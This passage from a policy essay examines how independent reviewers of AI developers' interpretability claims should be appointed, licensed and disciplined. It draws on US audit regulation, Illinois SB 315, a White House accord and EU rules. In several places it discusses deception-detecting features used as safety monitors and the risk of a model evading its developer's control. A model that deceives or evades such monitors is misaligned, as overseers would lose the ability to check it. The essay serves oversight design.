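The 4.6 per cent is an upper limit. Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge that the same data would fit if some faults were simply harder to find, in which case nine reviewers would all miss a fault only about 0.9 per cent of the time. Using different tools doesn't guarantee independence either. In an older experiment they cite, Knight and Leveson compared 27 programs written separately to the same specification and found that they failed together far more often than expected by chance.

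Their calculations also seem to suggest that changing the model matters more than changing who pays. An outside firm that uses the developer's model family reveals 8.9 per cent of faults in the worst case, and an internal team with different tools and secure records reveals 51.6 per cent. But these figures depend on rates they assumed, and the calculation leaves out whatever the human reviewers find for themselves. The figures do not justify letting developers review their own claims.

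A reviewer can reduce the problem while still using the developer's model. That model can sort through thousands of features, and another company's model can then label a random sample without seeing the original labels. For the few features the verdict depends on, a person should read the passages that activate them most strongly, and a sample of other passages, before looking at any label. The final scores should come from a short script that another reviewer can run on the recorded activations. The activation file should list the inputs and features it leaves out, because a record can be secure and accurate but still incomplete.

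## Put appointment and discipline in other hands

Whoever runs the tests that show whether a reviewer finds errors also picks the second reviewer, keeps the list of planted claims and decides what happens to a reviewer that misses most of them. A developer with these powers could use them to get rid of a strict reviewer. If reviewers held these powers over one another, they might go easy on colleagues who would soon be checking them.

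American audit firms checked one another for about 25 years. Deloitte reviewed Arthur Andersen in 2001 and passed it, around the time Enron was collapsing. Congress then created a public regulator for the firms that audit listed companies.

An outside body could choose interpretability reviewers, license them, inspect their work and punish bad work, or do only some of these jobs. The American audit regulator does all of these except choose the auditors, which companies still do themselves.

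### The US audit regulator

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 as a nonprofit corporation with five full-time members. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) appoints them and approves the board's rules and budget. Exactly two of the five must be current or former certified accountants. Members can't share in an audit firm's profits, although they may draw a fixed pension from one. A firm must register with the board before auditing a listed company.

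Most of the board's money comes from a compulsory fee that listed companies pay in proportion to their market value. By law, the fines it collects pay for accounting scholarships, so its budget doesn't grow when it punishes more firms. A licensing body for interpretability reviewers could easily copy this rule.

Inspectors make yearly visits to firms with more than 100 listed clients and visit smaller firms at least once every three years. They read the files of selected audits, many of them chosen because they look risky. In the most serious kind of deficiency, the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence, though the accounts may still have been right. Inspectors found such deficiencies in 29 per cent of the audits they examined in 2020, 46 per cent in 2023 and 39 per cent in 2024. At the four largest US firms, the rate fell from 26 per cent in 2023 to 20 per cent in 2024.

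These rates don't describe the average audit, because inspectors pick audits where they expect problems. A rate can also rise because inspectors have become stricter. But outsiders can ask about the published rates, and nobody publishes anything similar for reviewers of AI companies. In interpretability, the equivalent deficiency would be a reviewer endorsing a developer's claim to have found a deception feature without independently recording any activations or trying a second seed.

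The board can fine firms, suspend them, cancel their registration and bar individuals from the work. In 2024 it imposed its largest fine, $25 million, on KPMG's Dutch firm, where hundreds of staff had shared answers to internal training tests. The firm had also misled investigators about the sharing. Losing its licence would be a much bigger threat to a small interpretability lab than a fine.

### Did inspections improve audits?

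Some governments refused for years to let the board's inspectors visit audit firms on their territory. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States according to whether the board could inspect them. Those it could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might not survive and to report serious weaknesses in its financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of managing their earnings. The countries differed in other ways, but the study also compared auditors before and after inspections became possible, which rules out many of those differences as explanations.

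Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2020) found in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* that share prices responded more strongly to companies' earnings news once their auditors came under inspection. This suggests that investors trusted the figures more, though not necessarily that the figures were more accurate.

The public inspectors probably improved audits but told readers less about which firms were good. By law, the board keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret if the firm fixes the problems within a year. Lennox and Pittman (2010), in *Auditing the Auditors*, found no sign that companies used the board's reports to choose between auditors, and argued that outsiders had learned more from the old system of mutual checks.

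The improvement would be harder to repeat in interpretability. An accounting inspector can compare a file with detailed standards, but no standard specifies how many dictionaries a reviewer should retrain or what necessity score is good enough. Early inspectors would have to check simpler things, such as whether the reviewer followed its own plan and how well it did on planted claims.

### What the AI rules require

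Illinois is the only US state with a frontier AI law that requires yearly outside audits; the laws in California and New York don't, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). From 1 January 2028, section 10 of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires a frontier developer with yearly revenue above $500 million to hire a third party to check its compliance with that section. The section covers the developer's safety framework, its reports on new models and some of its public statements.

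The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the results. The audit report must name everyone who worked on it, list their conflicts of interest and explain how the auditor managed them. If Anthropic still owns part of Goodfire, it can't hire Goodfire for this audit. But OpenAI could, because section 10 doesn't mention stakes held by a rival. AEF-1 has the same gap. Section 10 also doesn't define "financial interest", so a court might have to decide whether Accenture's business selling Claude services counts as one.

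Section 10 requires no cooling-off period, rotation or licence for auditors. It requires them to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which hardly exist yet for frontier models. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer can redact the report before publishing it, and must describe and justify what it removed.

Whether this audit would cover the claim "this feature detects deception, and we monitor it" depends on how the developer uses the claim. The Act counts a model evading its developer's control as a catastrophic risk. If the developer's framework relies on the monitor to prevent that, the auditor would have to check that the developer runs the monitor as promised. The auditor could also examine whether the feature detects deception, because section 10 bars materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic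 risk. However, the Act excuses statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. With no accepted cut-offs, a developer could nearly always argue that a necessity score of 0.25 seemed good enough. If the claim appeared only in a research paper and had nothing to do with catastrophic risk, the audit wouldn't cover it. No auditor or court has yet tested this reading.

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI business signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it calls for an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether a company's internal controls work, and for an independent board committee to receive the findings. President Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duty.

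In December the companies agreed to hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also aim to have the board committee meet by the January date. The auditor may therefore sign its contract a month before anyone has settled the standards for the controls it will examine. Stan (2026) adds in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

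Under the accord, an auditor checks whether a company's controls work. If the company counts its deception monitor as a control, that check is closer to an interpretability review than a compliance audit is. But the auditor reports to the board, and the public might never see the result.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter commits signatories with the riskiest models to have them evaluated by qualified, independent outsiders. A company can skip this if the model is similar to one it has already shown to be safe, or if it searched properly and found nobody suitable. The code's example of a proper search is a public call for evaluators that stays open for 20 business days.

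Loss of control is one of the risks that signatories must assess, so an evaluator could well test a deception monitor. But its task is to evaluate the model's risks, which it could do without checking what the developer has published about a feature. The code also has no cooling-off period or limit on how long an evaluator can serve. The European think tank interface wants the EU's AI Office to accredit and oversee evaluators.

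The most specific independence rules are in a law about something else. Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor must meet these conditions:

- It has not sold the platform other services related to the matters under audit in the 12 months before the audit begins, and promises not to for 12 months after it ends.
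- It has not done these audits for the same platform for more than ten years in a row.
- Its fee doesn't depend on the result.

The 12-month ban after the audit is especially useful because it stops a company from rewarding a lenient auditor with a consulting contract as soon as the report is out. If a similar rule covered interpretability, Goodfire would have to wait a year after debugging OpenAI's training runs before it could review claims about them. Accenture could keep selling unrelated services, since the ban applies only to matters under audit. Platforms still choose their auditors, and large accounting firms did most of the first round of audits.

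| Rule | Who chooses the reviewer | Limits on ties | Would it reach the deception claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | No financial interest either way; fee can't depend on results; conflicts listed | Only if the claim concerns catastrophic risk |
| White House Accord | The developer | "Independent", with no definition | Yes, if the monitor counts as a control, but perhaps not in public |
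| EU code of practice | The developer | Independent, but no cooling-off or rotation | Possibly, as part of a test for loss of control |
| Digital Services Act, article 37 | The platform | Other services, tenure and fees | Only if the developer runs a very large platform or search engine and the claim bears on its duties there |

In all four cases the company under review picks its reviewer, so a developer could comply while choosing the most lenient qualified candidate. None of the four requires anyone to inspect the reviewer's work afterwards.

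### Proposals for licensing reviewers

Brundage and colleagues come closest to proposing an equivalent of the American audit regulator. They recommend a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could cancel a reviewer's accreditation, with the government giving final approval to its standards. Accreditation would have tiers and endorsements for particular specialties. The endorsements would suit interpretability, because an organisation good at testing for biological risks may know nothing about sparse autoencoders.

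Besides two-way cooling-off periods, they call for mandatory disclosure of financial relationships and urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. Standard contract terms would make it harder for developers to shop for a favourable auditor. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter on embedded evaluation is stricter about equity and revenue, but it applies only if developers and evaluators agree to its conditions, and nobody can lose a licence for breaking them.

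Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the White House Accord doesn't define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties before work starts, clear methods and an independent check on the quality of assessments. She warns that a firm shouldn't assess controls it helped design.

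Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assessments, which is disclosed in the article. Her criticism of the accord is correct regardless of this commercial interest. The interest matters more for the remedy, because compulsory accreditation would bring more work to firms that already have it. She does acknowledge, though it is awkward for a company like hers, that experience in assurance doesn't qualify someone to judge every part of an AI system.

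The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, is more worried about what reviewers would examine. In *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, it warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than it protects people. One of its examples is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of automated hiring tools but appears too narrow to have changed much.

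That law is a warning that independence rules are not enough. The city's rules bar an auditor who helped to develop the tool or has a direct financial interest in the employer or the seller. But the law covers only tools that weigh heavily in a hiring decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked 391 employers and found only 18 published audits. Some of the others may not have used such tools, but outsiders couldn't tell.

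A law on interpretability claims would have the same problem if developers could decide which claims matter enough to review. It could instead cover any claim about a model's internals that a developer cites in its safety framework or uses to justify a release. The reviewer would also need to be free to follow a problem beyond the claim. The Center for Democracy and Technology argued in *Assessing AI* (2025) that impartial scrutiny must have no limits on its scope or on how investigators describe their findings.

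### The licensing body could be captured too

KPMG obtained the American audit regulator's secret inspection plans by hiring one of its staff and cultivating others who wanted jobs at the firm. A licensing body for interpretability would draw on a much smaller group of experts. Its inspectors would probably come from METR, Apollo Research or the developers, and many would hope to return to those organizations.

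Politicians can also weaken a regulator without the industry's help. In 2010 the Supreme Court struck down the rule that protected the audit board's members from dismissal without cause, so the SEC can now remove them at will. It removed the chair in 2021, and in 2025 another chair resigned at the request of the SEC's new head. That year House Republicans tried to abolish the board and give its work to the SEC, but the plan failed on a procedural point in the Senate. The board entered 2026 with a budget about 9 per cent smaller than the year before. In January the SEC named a new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, who had spent most of his career at Ernst & Young.

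His background isn't evidence of capture, since someone there has to know how audits work. But the episode shows how quickly a new government can change the leadership and budget of a supposedly independent body. An American AI licensing body would be just as exposed, especially under an administration that tells AI firms to police themselves.

Supporters can reply that a developer currently holds all the powers a licensing body might misuse, and that licensing would take some of them away. That is fair, but a captured regulator could still do harm by giving weak reviews official approval. Publicity is the protection I would least like to lose.

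If the body has to publish every reviewer's results on planted claims and every licence it grants or cancels, outsiders can notice when it stops finding faults. Having one organisation choose the reviewers and another inspect them also helps, because a developer would then have to influence both.

### Early standards may favour the organisations that write them

The companies that signed the White House Accord will meet regularly to set "standards and best practices" for AI safety, according to Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*. These companies know the systems best, but they would also help decide what counts as a pass. If they agreed that a circuit need only explain 60 per cent of a behaviour, a reviewer who asked for more would seem unreasonable.

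Reviewers also have interests here. Staff of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company helped write *Frontier AI Auditing*, and all four organisations could seek accreditation under the system it proposes. The paper notes that authorship doesn't imply an organisation's endorsement. It also makes sense for such a proposal to draw on people who have done the work.

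Credit ratings show how long an early advantage can last. In 1975 the SEC began officially recognising rating agencies, starting with the three largest. *The Credit Rating Agencies* (White, 2010) reports that the SEC recognised only four more over the next 25 years, and that mergers had brought the total back to three by the end of 2000. The SEC never published clear criteria for recognition. Congress opened up the process in 2006, but the same three agencies still issue well over 90 per cent of ratings. Some of that dominance comes from reputation and would exist without official recognition.

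A licensing body can reduce this risk by publishing its entry criteria and basing them on results. An unknown university group that finds most of the planted flaws in a test model should get a licence, even if it has never worked with a frontier developer and doesn't use sparse autoencoders. The criteria should expire after a year or two unless the body renews them, because interpretability methods change quickly. Developers and reviewers could comment on drafts, but people with no stake in either should hold most of the votes.

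### Strict rules may leave nobody to do the work

DeFond and Lennox (2011), in *The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality*, counted more than 600 small audit firms that left the market when US audit firms came under public inspection. The firms that left had been worse on average than those that stayed, and their former clients got stricter auditors. Losing reviewers can therefore be a good thing, but unlike accounting, interpretability doesn't have plenty of other reviewers to take over.

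Suppose a rule on ties bars any given reviewer from any given developer with probability $c$. With $n$ reviewers and $d$ developers, the chance that at least one developer has nobody eligible is

$$1-(1-c^n)^d$$

For six developers and a rule that bars 60 per cent of pairings, this is about 10 per cent with eight reviewers and 77 per cent with three. If a milder rule bars only 30 per cent, the figure for three reviewers falls to 15 per cent. These figures are only a rough guide because the formula assumes that ties are statistically independent, and a reviewer with ties to one developer often has ties to others.

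Letting an outside body choose the reviewer doesn't create more reviewers. In England, a central company appoints the auditors of almost all local councils and similar bodies, so those bodies can't pick a lenient one. But only about 1 per cent of audits for 2022–23 were finished by the deadline, because there were too few auditors, the fees had been too low for years and the work had grown more complicated. An interpretability scheme could face similar delays if it set its fees before finding out how many teams could do the work.

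The shortage goes beyond interpretability specialists. Maurice Chiodo tells Krywko that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, because otherwise nobody can audit that role. Few small organisations could staff such a team alone, so Brundage and colleagues suggest subcontracting and consortia. A consortium could also keep a person with a conflict of interest off the affected part of the audit and still use everyone else.

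Some reviews will still need an exception to the rules on ties. The EU code lets a developer go without an outside evaluator if it searches and fails to find one, which gives the developer a reason to offer terms no good evaluator would accept. A licensing body should decide on exceptions instead, after looking at the fee, the access offered and who turned the job down. It could then allow a reviewer with a disclosed tie to do the work for one year, with a second reviewer repeating the judgments the tie affects.

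Developers can give up some control before a law requires it. Several of them could ask a university or a standards organisation to keep a list of qualified reviewers, draw one at random for each review and hear complaints about the result. Each developer could object to a reviewer only for a stated reason, such as a security risk or a job at a competitor, and the organisation would publish how often each developer objected. A voluntary panel couldn't fine anybody or force a developer to stay, but a developer that left after a bad review would have to leave publicly.
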